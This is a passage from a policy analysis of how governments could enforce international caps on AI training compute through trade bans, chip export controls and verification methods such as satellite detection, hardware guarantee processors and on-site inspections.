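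The rebound would be less of a problem with AI than with satellites. If certified AI developers took over an excluded rival's customers, they would earn more, but the limit would still cap their training runs.

A small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could justify the cost of a ban. Suppose, for illustration, that a country with access to the best model earns 0.5 per cent more each year than it would with the best model still on sale, and that the ban lasts three years. The ban then costs the country 1.5 per cent of one year's income. If the country considers a catastrophe as bad as losing 30 years' income, the ban is worth this cost as long as it lowers the chance of catastrophe by at least 0.05 percentage points, or one in 2,000.

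A large importing country that took the danger seriously might well expect that much. A small country that provides 1 per cent of a developer's revenue might doubt that its ban would make any difference, and it would be just as safe if larger countries imposed the ban without it. Countries must put the ban into law before they are certified, which is meant to stop them from reasoning this way, but this would work only if losing the certificate hurt them more than losing access to the model.

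### Whether trade law would allow it

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules normally prevent members from discriminating between trading partners. The main agreements on goods and services make an exception for restrictions that are necessary to protect life or health, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. A separate exception lets a country take action it considers necessary for its essential security, but in 2019 a WTO panel in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia held that panels can review whether the conditions for using it exist.

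Trager and colleagues conclude in their appendix that a trade bar on AI could probably satisfy these rules, although they note that whether the rules cover AI at all is debatable. The WTO judges whether a restriction is necessary by considering how important its purpose is, how much it contributes to that purpose, how severely it restricts trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think the bar's purpose is clearly important enough and that the bar would probably pass if it reduced the risks effectively. Resale, copying and hidden use would make its effectiveness harder to show. An agreed international standard would help, because the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade favours rules based on such standards.

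The closest precedent is a United States ban on shrimp from countries that it had not certified as protecting sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban served a legitimate purpose but found that the United States had applied it unfairly. One objection was that the ban excluded even shrimp caught by turtle-safe methods if they came from an uncertified country.

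The United States revised its programme, and the WTO Appellate Body upheld it in 2001. According to the Appellate Body, the United States would certify countries whose requirements were comparable in effectiveness to its own, provided they made a credible effort to enforce them. The revised rules also admitted individual shipments of turtle-safe shrimp from uncertified countries.

This supports the idea of certifying countries, but the exception for safe shipments would cause problems with AI. If certified countries had to admit small, compliant models from a country that was exceeding the limit, its developers could keep their foreign customers while they or their government trained larger models at home. If certified countries refused, they could face the same complaint that succeeded against the United States in 1998, and might then have to rely on the security exception.

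A country that lost such a case might still be able to delay the consequences. The Appellate Body stopped hearing new appeals in December 2019, after the United States blocked the appointment of new members. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing it, unless both sides have agreed to another way of hearing appeals.

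## Withholding chips: how concentrated computing power is and how easily it moves

Withholding chips might prevent a forbidden training run, whereas closing a market can affect only runs that come after a breach. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them, but very few companies can make an advanced chip. Armed forces need chips as much as companies do, so the military exemption in Trager and colleagues' scheme would be a smaller gap.

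### Who makes AI chips

An AI chip starts as a design, which a factory prints onto silicon using lithography machines that project the circuit pattern with light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light. The finished processor goes into a package with high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips close enough to feed it data at very high speed. Scher and colleagues found that a handful of companies dominated every stage in 2025.

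| Stage | Main suppliers | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nvidia (the vast majority of AI chips) | United States |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (about 90 per cent) | Taiwan |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (all of them) | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea and United States |

Nvidia has some competition in AI chip design from Google and Amazon, but all three rely on TSMC to make their chips. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants can run the manufacturing process behind most AI chips.

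China has a separate chip supply chain led by Huawei, which designs the Ascend series. Estimates of how far it lags vary widely. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's compute output at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output, which implies a gap of more than 200-fold.

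Memory is Huawei's tightest constraint. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as its domestic suppliers provided that year, it would still produce only about 11 per cent as much compute as Nvidia.

Withholding chipmaking equipment takes effect more slowly than withholding chips, but the effect lasts longer, because a chip is typically useful for only a few years while a factory can keep producing new ones. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join an agreement, build up its chip industry and then leave, so they would restrict equipment sales even between members.

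### Where the chips are

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a survey of more than 500 machines, found about 75 per cent of their total performance in the United States and 15 per cent in China, a split similar to that in Bogaart and colleagues' figures for AI compute deliveries.

A data centre's location doesn't determine who uses its chips. SpaceX's AI business owns Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre by compute in November 2026, but shares it with Anthropic and the makers of Cursor. A site in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon runs for Anthropic was slightly larger by electrical power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

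Analysts compare sites in H100-equivalents, which ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* defines as peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of one Nvidia H100 chip. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) examines a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the campus's cooling equipment to estimate its power, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. Only two of the other Chinese sites they reviewed in depth seemed likely to match or slightly exceed it.

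The table combines their estimate with figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* and *Colossus 2*. The last three rows are calculations from those figures. The training time assumes that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed and that each site can work as one cluster.

| | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 81,000 | 1,112,000 |
| Power for computing | 170 MW | 946 MW |
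| Estimated cost | $6.4 billion | $35.8 billion |
| H100-equivalents per megawatt | about 480 | about 1,180 |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | $79,000 | $32,000 |
| Time to perform 10^26 operations | 14 to 15 days | about 25 hours |

Horinger has about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's compute and needs roughly two and a half times as much money and power per unit of compute. It could still exceed a cap of 10^26 operations in about two weeks and match the largest known training run in about ten weeks. Cottier and Bye estimate its capacity at 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, and even at the low end it would pass 10^26 operations in about a month.

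A country that lost its supply of chips could therefore still break such a cap with the chips it already had, but its computing power would stop growing. Epoch AI finds that the compute of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, the leading site's compute would quadruple in 14 months while the country's biggest site stayed the same size. This would matter to a country that broke the limit to get ahead, because its rivals could resume training with much more compute.

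### An agreement that supplies chips only to members

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted an agreement under which only members could obtain chips. The United States and China would lead it. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations, which is a five-hundredth of the largest known run. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need advance approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

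Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the cap by mid-2025, some with weights that anyone can download. The agreement would let people use these models but forbid training them further with more than 10^23 operations. It would also restrict research into better training methods, which a cap on compute doesn't limit.

Each member would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Companies would still own their chips, and those with small clusters could use them remotely after the move.

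A technical body would have to approve every transfer of AI chips, and would normally approve sales between members and refuse sales to outsiders. Selling manufacturing equipment, even to another member, would need the consent of every country on an executive council, at first only the United States and China. Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the members could stop these rentals too.

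This reverses the satellite arrangement. There, the country with the customers sets the condition, while here the countries with the supplies do.

The voting rules would also change who can withhold chips, because each council member could veto the technical body's decisions. Read literally, the veto would let China block shipments of new chips to the United States, a power it does not have now. But the council acts only by consensus, so either country could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The other country could then act alone, and the draft allows sabotage or military strikes as a last resort.

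A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under the other countries' supervision. That would remove the problem of chips already in place, but a country leaving in order to train frontier AI would have a strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

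They suggest that negotiators could add stronger measures. The United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters that would shut them down permanently, or members could place important data centres in third countries. New chips could also contain locks that stopped them from working unless several countries kept renewing their permission. Countries could then threaten to disable these chips once they were in use, as well as to withhold new ones. However, Scher and colleagues expect that it will take another two to five years to develop security features that could withstand a determined government.

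### American conditions on buying chips

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and its rules show how a government can make access conditional. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy almost freely. Countries under an American arms embargo, including China, could expect to be refused. Most others received an allowance of about 50,000 advanced chips each through 2027, and the White House said a government could double its allowance by aligning its export controls and technology security with those of the United States.

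That offer was close to a bilateral condition in Jain and Rao's sense, because a company's access depended on its country's rules. But it did not limit training. The rule used a threshold of 10^26 operations only to decide which models' weights needed an export licence, and a country that put 50,000 H100s into one data centre could have passed that threshold in about 23 days.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and negotiated access case by case instead. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. At Cottier and Bye's rate of about 2.5 H100s for a chip of this generation, each allowance exceeded the combined computing power of all the chips at Horinger.

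In January 2026 the department began considering licences to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China. Exporters had to show, among other things, that American customers would not face shortages and that shipments to China would stay below half the volume sold in the United States.

The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Its stated purpose is to make it harder for those companies to train advanced models on American chips. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. It also formally repeals the diffusion rule.

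Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for significant compute as 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip speed. This equals about 760 H100s by the conversion Scher and colleagues use. A customer renting that many could reach 10^24 operations in about 15 days but would need more than four years to reach 10^26. The threshold is therefore low enough to rule out frontier training at any one data centre, but not low enough to rule out training above Scher and colleagues' cap.

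The Bureau of Industry and Security will also consider import restrictions and tighter chip controls for countries that tolerate evasion. This approach would combine denying chips with closing product markets. The Bureau would judge governments by how well they supervise companies, as would happen under Trager and colleagues' certificates.

None of these rules was tied to a limit on training. The November rule comes closest, but it restricts who may train rather than how much, and an American company can use as many chips as it can buy. China cannot recover access by keeping its training runs below an agreed size. A penalty encourages compliance only if complying ends it, so the existing controls can slow China's developers without giving their government a reason to accept a limit.

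Because the United States already withholds its best chips from China, it also has less left to threaten it with. It could instead offer access in return for restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more compute than its own industry could produce until at least 2028 or 2029. That would be a large reward, but it would also give about 37 times Horinger's compute to a country that might later break the agreement.

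### How compute crosses borders

Chinese developers stayed close to the American frontier partly by using smuggled Nvidia chips and renting others just outside China, according to *AI* (Parekh 2026). The size of the smuggling trade is very uncertain. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If most were as fast as an H100, 140,000 chips would provide more computing power than Horinger now has.

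Renting is probably a larger source of computing power for China. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post, put the foreign computing power China uses remotely at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s. The forecast dates from October, before the new American rule. Under that rule, data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

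Companies can transfer the use of computing power without moving any chips. In May 2026 Anthropic signed an agreement to use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with about 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. A foreign customer could do the same if the site's owner and the government allowed it. A developer needs only a contract and a fast connection, while satellite operators have to deal with physical distance and radio licences.

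Yet a government can end a rental more easily than it can recover a smuggled chip, which stays out of reach for as long as it works. Rented chips stay with a company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia, in a country that wants to keep trading with the United States. Rental, the larger channel, may therefore be easier to close than smuggling, provided that data centres know who their customers are.

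Companies can also build data centres abroad. The November rule adds a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. It exempts companies with American headquarters or parent companies if they meet reporting requirements. The rule could push construction towards unlisted countries, but the bureau can add those to the list too.

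Splitting one training run across several sites would weaken any rule that judges each site separately. The November rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centres together. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) considers the harder case of small clusters that nobody monitors. Governments could lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters or restrict their memory, but tracking smaller clusters would be more costly and intrusive.

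### Where refused chips go

In the satellite example, the other fleet's expansion offset 60 per cent of the charged fleet's cutback. When chips are scarce, other buyers can offset all of it. Suppose chipmakers can produce 100 units a year and five countries buy 20 each. If the makers refuse to sell to one country, the other four can buy 25 each, and total sales remain at 100. If the excluded country then starts making 4 units a year of its own, the world total rises to 104. Jain and Rao's model rules out such an increase for satellites.

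Whether this matters depends on who gets the chips. If the four other countries keep the training limit, they will use the extra chips to run existing models or train small ones. But if the agreement collapsed, the chips would also let them race faster, which is the danger Aarne and Petrie described.

The chipmakers could prevent the rebound by cutting production to 80. No one could do the same in orbit, since any country with a rocket can add satellites. Scher and colleagues' executive council could cap annual chip production at a level that allows for replacing ageing chips and modest growth. In the example, the makers would lose a fifth of their sales, although higher prices might make up some of the loss.

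When chips are scarce, a seller loses little by refusing one buyer, because another will take the chips, and the refused buyer has fewer other suppliers. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Huawei has put off selling AI chips worldwide because demand in China exceeds its supply. For now, a country outside China that lost access to American chips would struggle to replace them with Chinese ones. If the shortage ended, the seller would lose more by refusing a buyer, and the buyer could more easily find chips elsewhere.

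### The countries that control supply

The countries best placed to withhold chips are also among those most able to break a limit. The United States has most of the world's AI compute, and under the foreign direct product rule, its export controls apply to many chips made abroad with American technology. The US government can therefore forbid TSMC to supply a Chinese customer, but no other government has comparable power over Nvidia.

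The United States still depends on foreign suppliers. Taiwan could withhold processors, South Korea could withhold memory, and the Netherlands could withhold the machines for new chip factories. This gives a coalition of middle powers more influence over American training than its share of compute suggests. But Taiwan is unlikely to enforce a limit against the United States because it relies on American military support. China also has influence, through its exports of important materials. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to China before China would resume shipping those materials.

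Roussel and colleagues' model makes this imbalance look less harmful. In their unequal case, the country that is behind needs a stronger fear of catastrophe before it will pause, so it is more likely to need outside pressure. If China is behind, American control over chips puts pressure roughly where it is needed. But that control does nothing to restrain an American government that decides its lead is worth exploiting, and China would have little reason to sign an agreement that only its rival could enforce.

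### Denial and domestic production

A country that fears losing its supply of chips will look for another. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports that Chinese cloud companies bought the vast majority of their AI chips from Nvidia until about 18 months before the article. They now mainly seek Huawei's Ascend 950PR. The Chinese developer DeepSeek optimised its V4 model, released in April 2026, for Huawei's hardware.

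Beijing wants a domestic chip industry for reasons beyond export controls. It is drafting a plan to spend about $295 billion over five years on a national network of AI data centres, with at least 80 per cent of the technology coming from Chinese suppliers. It might have supported Huawei even if Nvidia's chips had remained available, though fewer companies would have needed to buy Huawei's.

The switch has been difficult. SemiAnalysis reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of one DeepSeek model. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that developers in China will prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

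China also makes far fewer chips than Beijing's plans require. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* describes a site with a nominal capacity of one gigawatt. At Horinger's ratio of chips to power, filling it would take about 665,000 Ascend chips, four-fifths of the 812,000 AI chips Huawei shipped in the previous year. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC is already running its most advanced stable process at more than 93 per cent of capacity.

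Withholding chips therefore still hurts a country, but it becomes less effective as the country's own chip industry grows. Once the country has its own designers, factories and programmers, restoring foreign supplies will not make it as dependent as it was before. A government that uses the threat of withholding chips in an ordinary trade dispute may find the threat weaker when it later tries to enforce a training limit.

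### How control over compute decays

Barnett, a colleague and co-author of Scher's, identifies 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Several concern the spread of hardware. Governments may fail to find smuggled chips, or may hide chips of their own in military data centres. They may also stockpile chips if they expect a limit, so a long public negotiation could leave inspectors with more compute to find.

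A limit could fail even if governments tracked nearly every chip. One per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 could perform 10^26 operations in about 105 days. Barnett points out that the absolute number of missing chips matters, not their share of the total. That number can grow even while the share stays constant. New chips should be easier to follow than those already sold, because they come from so few factories.

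Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 10^26 operations to train today. The requirement would fall to 10^24 in just over four years at the slower rate, and in less than 14 months at the faster one. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could then train the model in two years. If progress continued, a single consumer chip might eventually be enough, and withholding specialised chips would no longer prevent the training.

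Chip denial also has to come before the dangerous training run finishes. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but a small cluster can run it afterwards. The weights of the largest open models occupy about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Other countries could not confirm that every copy was gone, even if the owner had deleted them all.

Barnett also judges that governments could reverse weak enforcement or a refusal to accept inspections by changing policy. In Barnett's view, recovering widely scattered chips would be difficult, and undoing algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. These are judgements rather than measurements, and Barnett's institute favours an early halt. But they suggest that governments should start tracking chips well before they agree on a limit, because they may not be able to find the chips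 later.

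## Whether a breach would be seen

Orbit has no borders, so any country with good enough radars and telescopes can watch what others do there. Work inside a data centre is harder to observe because the building stands on some government's territory and the work leaves few traces outside.

### What tracking shows in orbit

At the end of 2025, ESA counted 44,964 tracked objects around the Earth. It could not match about a quarter of them to any launch, but nearly all of those were on higher or more elongated orbits. Of the 25,060 objects that stay in low orbit, only 45 were unmatched.

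Each satellite should also have a state of registry, because a 1975 convention requires states to register what they launch. Silverstein (2023), in *Verifying Compliance*, found that states do this irregularly and that advanced space powers are among the laxest, partly because they don't want to discuss secret satellites. But ESA reports that the delay between launch and registration is getting shorter.

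Trackers do not see most small debris, including most of the 1.2 million pieces larger than a centimetre and another 130 million that ESA's model puts between a millimetre and a centimetre. Even when trackers see the fragments, they may not know what produced them. ESA lists the cause of 27.5 per cent of the 661 confirmed break-ups since 1957 as unknown. To work out how much debris each country had caused, a treaty's members would have to count satellites, disposals and known break-ups and estimate the rest, because they could not measure the total directly.

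Tracking also misses some of what operators do. A satellite that drains its fuel tanks to prevent a later explosion can look the same from the ground as one adjusting its orbit. But anyone tracking a dead satellite can see whether it has come down, which is what the American five-year rule requires.

### Three questions about AI training

Under a training limit, other countries would want to know whether a government has a large undeclared data centre, whether the chips in a known data centre are training a model or serving users, and whether a particular run exceeds the cap. No single method reliably establishes all three.

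| Method | Is there a large data centre? | Training or serving? | Is a run over the cap? | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Usually, above about 10 megawatts | No | No, but a site's size limits what it could have done | In use |
| Electricity records | Often, though some other industries look similar | Only with meters inside the site | No | Usable where power companies cooperate |
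| Chip records | They show who owns chips more often than where the chips are | No | No | Partial, with no international register |
| Inspections | They can confirm a suspicion | Yes, with instruments | Yes, if the logs are complete | Familiar from arms control, but no AI inspectorate exists |
| Reports from the chips | Rough location | Yes | Yes | In development |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they worked on the run | Possible now, but unpredictable |

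In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) sort such methods by purpose. Some stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, some keep new chips from leaving the monitored system, and some find existing chips that were never in it. For each purpose, they look for an enforcement breaking point, the level of compute below which a policy stops working.

They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Inspectors can watch monitored chips however low the cap is, and very few factories make new chips. But a hidden site gets harder to find as it gets smaller. Yet the eight proposals they reviewed concentrate on chips that are already under control.

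### Finding a data centre

Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. The table shows how Koopmanschap and Barten describe sites of different sizes, and how long each site would need for a training run. The times use the same assumptions as the earlier comparison of Horinger and Colossus 2.

| H100-equivalents | What is visible from above | Time to perform 10^26 operations | Time to perform 10^24 operations |
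|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A very large site that is difficult to conceal | 12 days | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building of this size | 4 months | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 3 years | 12 days |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 32 years | 4 months |

Joshua Clymer's classifier for satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts can power about 10,000 H100s, which could perform roughly 3 × 10^26 operations in a year. If a secret run can last that long, satellite images alone are not enough to enforce a cap much below that figure. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set caps ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

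Satellites detect heat rather than compute, so the type of chip matters. At the ratios of computing to power given earlier, ten megawatts would support about 11,800 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 but only 4,800 at Horinger. For the same amount of computing, a secret programme using Huawei's chips would be easier to spot than one using Nvidia's, at least until Huawei's became more efficient.

Electricity records have a similar limit, because data centres draw a high, steady load day and night, but so do cryptocurrency mines, of which the United States alone has at least 137. The power company also has to hand over its records, and it might not do so if its government is hiding the site. Aircraft can take sharper pictures than satellites but need permission to fly over.

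Sales records are better evidence of who owns AI chips than of where the chips are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch's catalogue of data centres, which covers only large sites, accounts for 15 per cent of the chips.

People may notice a breach that instruments don't detect. A small site employs fewer people who might reveal it, but Barnett points out that relatively few researchers can advance the frontier, so a government might struggle to recruit them into a secret programme without anyone noticing.

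### What the chips are doing

Inspectors need instruments inside a known data centre to learn what its chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips work on one model and constantly exchange updates to its parameters. A chip that serves users needs to communicate only with the few others that hold the same copy of the model. Sensors on network cables and power lines can detect this difference without reading the data.

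Newer training methods make training harder to distinguish from serving users, because in the later stages the model attempts tasks, and its chips behave much the same way in both cases. Many data centres also mix AI chips with ordinary ones. Scher and colleagues think separating the two could sometimes be more trouble than monitoring a mixed site.

It is harder still to tell whether a run exceeds the cap, because a large site does so much permitted work. Colossus 2 would need 25 hours to perform 10^26 operations, which is less than 0.3 per cent of a year. Inspectors would have to account for almost everything the chips did that year to rule out one forbidden run of that size.

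Inspectors could first calculate the most work the site could have done, based on its chips and running time. The owner's declared jobs should add up to the total the meters recorded. To check a declaration, inspectors could choose a short stretch of a training run, repeat it on chips they trust, and see whether the parameters come out the same. The agreement would also have to define what counts as a single run, since a developer can train one model in stages, at several sites, or starting from an older model.

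Inspectors would still have less to check under a cap than under many other rules. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists safety tests, their results and the uses of a finished model among the things a verification system might confirm. For a cap, inspectors need to know only how much compute went into each run.

Chips could do some of this accounting themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a guarantee processor, a security chip that is attached to each AI chip and produces verifiable reports of what the AI chip has done. The processor would sign these reports with a secret digital key, so anyone who extracted the key could forge them.

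Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors test about one finished device in a thousand very thoroughly. If the tests always revealed tampering, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices. With 10,000 altered devices, which is closer to what a secret frontier run would need, the chance would be above 99.9 per cent. But a thief who wanted to copy a powerful model out of a monitored data centre might need only one altered device, which inspectors would probably miss.

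Estimates of when such hardware will be ready vary. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) says that some hardware methods need more research and that nobody yet knows how well they work in practice. Scher and colleagues estimated that features able to withstand a determined government would take two to five years. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a US–China agreement called Plan A. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) estimates that the agreement's verification technology would take one to two years to develop.

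Until then, governments would have to rely on resident inspectors, cameras and sensors. If these left too much doubt, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten count on this as a last resort, but Barnett notes that it would mean giving up the economic benefits of running existing models.

### Why a fixed cap loses its meaning

Even a perfectly enforced cap permits more dangerous models as training methods improve. If a better method gets the same results with half the parameters and half the text, the run needs only a quarter of the operations. Developers find such savings by choosing better text, designing models that use only some of their parameters for each fragment of text, and training on the answers of stronger models.

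To keep the same abilities out of reach, negotiators would have to lower the cap as fast as training methods improved. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 H100s today, 1,000 would be enough in about two years at the slowest rate of progress that Barnett cites, and in less than seven months at the fastest. Inspectors would then have to find a building with the same cooling equipment as a hotel.

A cap on training also does not limit how much more capable models become when they run for longer on each problem. If longer runs made existing models dangerous, governments would have to monitor the chips that run models for users as well.

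Barnett thinks a limit lasting more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. Governments could track researchers and interview them about their work, but researchers could move to a country that refused to take part. Interviews would also reveal less as AI systems did more of the research.

### How large a hidden programme could be

Scher and colleagues consider sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, and think intelligence services can probably locate sites with as few as 10,000. Koopmanschap and Barten also think most sites with 10,000 are detectable if nobody is trying to conceal them. But they say that if a government is trying to hide a site, observers cannot rule out one with between 10,000 and 100,000.

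These judgements are compatible. An intelligence service might be likely to find a secret site with 20,000 chips and still be unable to assure its government that no such site exists. Koopmanschap and Barten base their lower figure on a single study of public images and acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Production figures give a rough upper bound on the number of chips that could be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips not yet linked to an owner, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million H100s could perform 10^26 operations in little more than a day, but they could not all be at one hidden site because they would need about 1,000 megawatts, slightly more than Colossus 2.

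Plan A aims to track 98.5 per cent of chips. With today's stock, that would leave about 300,000 untracked, and if each matched an H100, they could together perform 10^26 operations in four days. Tracking 98.5 per cent would therefore not be enough to enforce a cap of 10^26 operations today. But Plan A would not pause development until the mid-2030s, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and that share might be enough if forbidden runs by then needed far more compute than they would today.

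*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody had seriously investigated how easily underwater data centers could be detected, and that it was unclear whether they could support frontier training.

### When inspections threaten security

Inspectors allowed to go anywhere could settle many of these doubts, but a country may refuse such access even if it is complying. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that arms control is rare for this reason. In Gan's summary, the transparency needed to assure others of compliance can threaten a country's security. Monitoring has to reveal enough to expose cheating without helping a rival to attack or catch up. If one country insists on more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they cannot reach an agreement, even one that would leave both better off.

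In the 1963 talks on banning nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections to allow each year. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that required intrusive inspection.

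An AI inspection could reveal training methods that a rival could copy, or show where a country's most valuable data centres are and how they get their power. Military sites are the hardest case. Barnett expects some governments to refuse to let inspectors count the chips there. Other countries could not then tell whether the refusal protected ordinary military secrets or a forbidden training run.

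Guarantee processors could confirm that a training run stayed below the cap without revealing the model or the data, but rivals would have to trust the processors. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, and a government might fear that a security chip had been weakened in the same way.

Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals could design the security processor together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Both processors would still need a tamper-proof enclosure that all sides trusted. Aarne and Petrie think duplicating the security parts could be affordable, even if it raised their cost from 5 to 10 per cent of the AI chip's cost.

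Some proposals treat openness as a benefit. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports sharing research because "We could learn what's scary and stop doing that". This argument is most persuasive to governments that fear an accident more than they fear each other. A government that thinks its methods give it a lead would expect to lose that lead to a rival by sharing them.

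Guarantee processors could make inspections of declared chips much less intrusive, but they cannot show that a country has no undeclared ones. Inspectors would have to search for those, and the places most worth searching are the ones governments most want to keep closed. Gan's model omits this problem because it counts only the resources that monitoring uses. If monitoring also made countries less secure, they would accept less of it, and the agreement would end sooner.

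### Visible products and hidden processes

A country that sets conditions on satellites can check many of those conditions itself. Its regulator can read the satellite's design and disposal plan before granting a licence, and radar will later show whether the satellite came down. A regulator can also test what an AI model does, but cannot reliably tell from the finished model how much compute went into training it. Shrimp posed a similar problem in the American turtle case, since they look the same whatever net caught them.

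The American government handled that problem by certifying the exporting country's rules, and Trager and colleagues would do the same for AI. A certificate is only reliable if the inspections behind it are, and a government that wanted to exceed the cap would also control the national regulator. That government might also not sell the resulting model abroad, so importing countries would have no product to examine.

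Conditions on chip supply are easier to check at first, because new chips come from a few factories and their makers know the buyers. Once a buyer has installed a chip, the supplier finds it as hard as anyone else to learn what the chip is doing.

### False alarms and disputed evidence

Uncertain evidence weakens a trade penalty because some penalties fall on countries that have kept the agreement. In the example at the start, a country got 3 if both countries kept the limit, 4 if it alone broke the limit, and 2 less if it suffered a trade penalty. Suppose three independent monitoring methods each have a 40 per cent chance of revealing a breach and a 5 per cent chance of falsely indicating one when a country complies.

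| When the penalty applies | Chance that a breach brings the penalty | Chance that a compliant country suffers it | Payoff for keeping the limit | Payoff for breaking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is only one method, and it raises an alarm | 40% | 5% | 2.90 | 3.20 |
| Any of the three methods raises an alarm | 78% | 14% | 2.71 | 2.43 |
| At least two of the three raise an alarm | 35% | Less than 1% | 2.99 | 3.30 |

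Combining detection methods can make a weak system strong enough to deter a breach, but only if an alarm from any one method triggers the penalty. A compliant country would then be penalised about one time in seven, and a government that meant to comply might not sign up to that. If the parties require a second method to confirm the first, false accusations nearly disappear, but a country would again gain by breaking the limit. Gan's example assumes that every finding is true and public, so its detection threshold of about 32 per cent does not account for false alarms.

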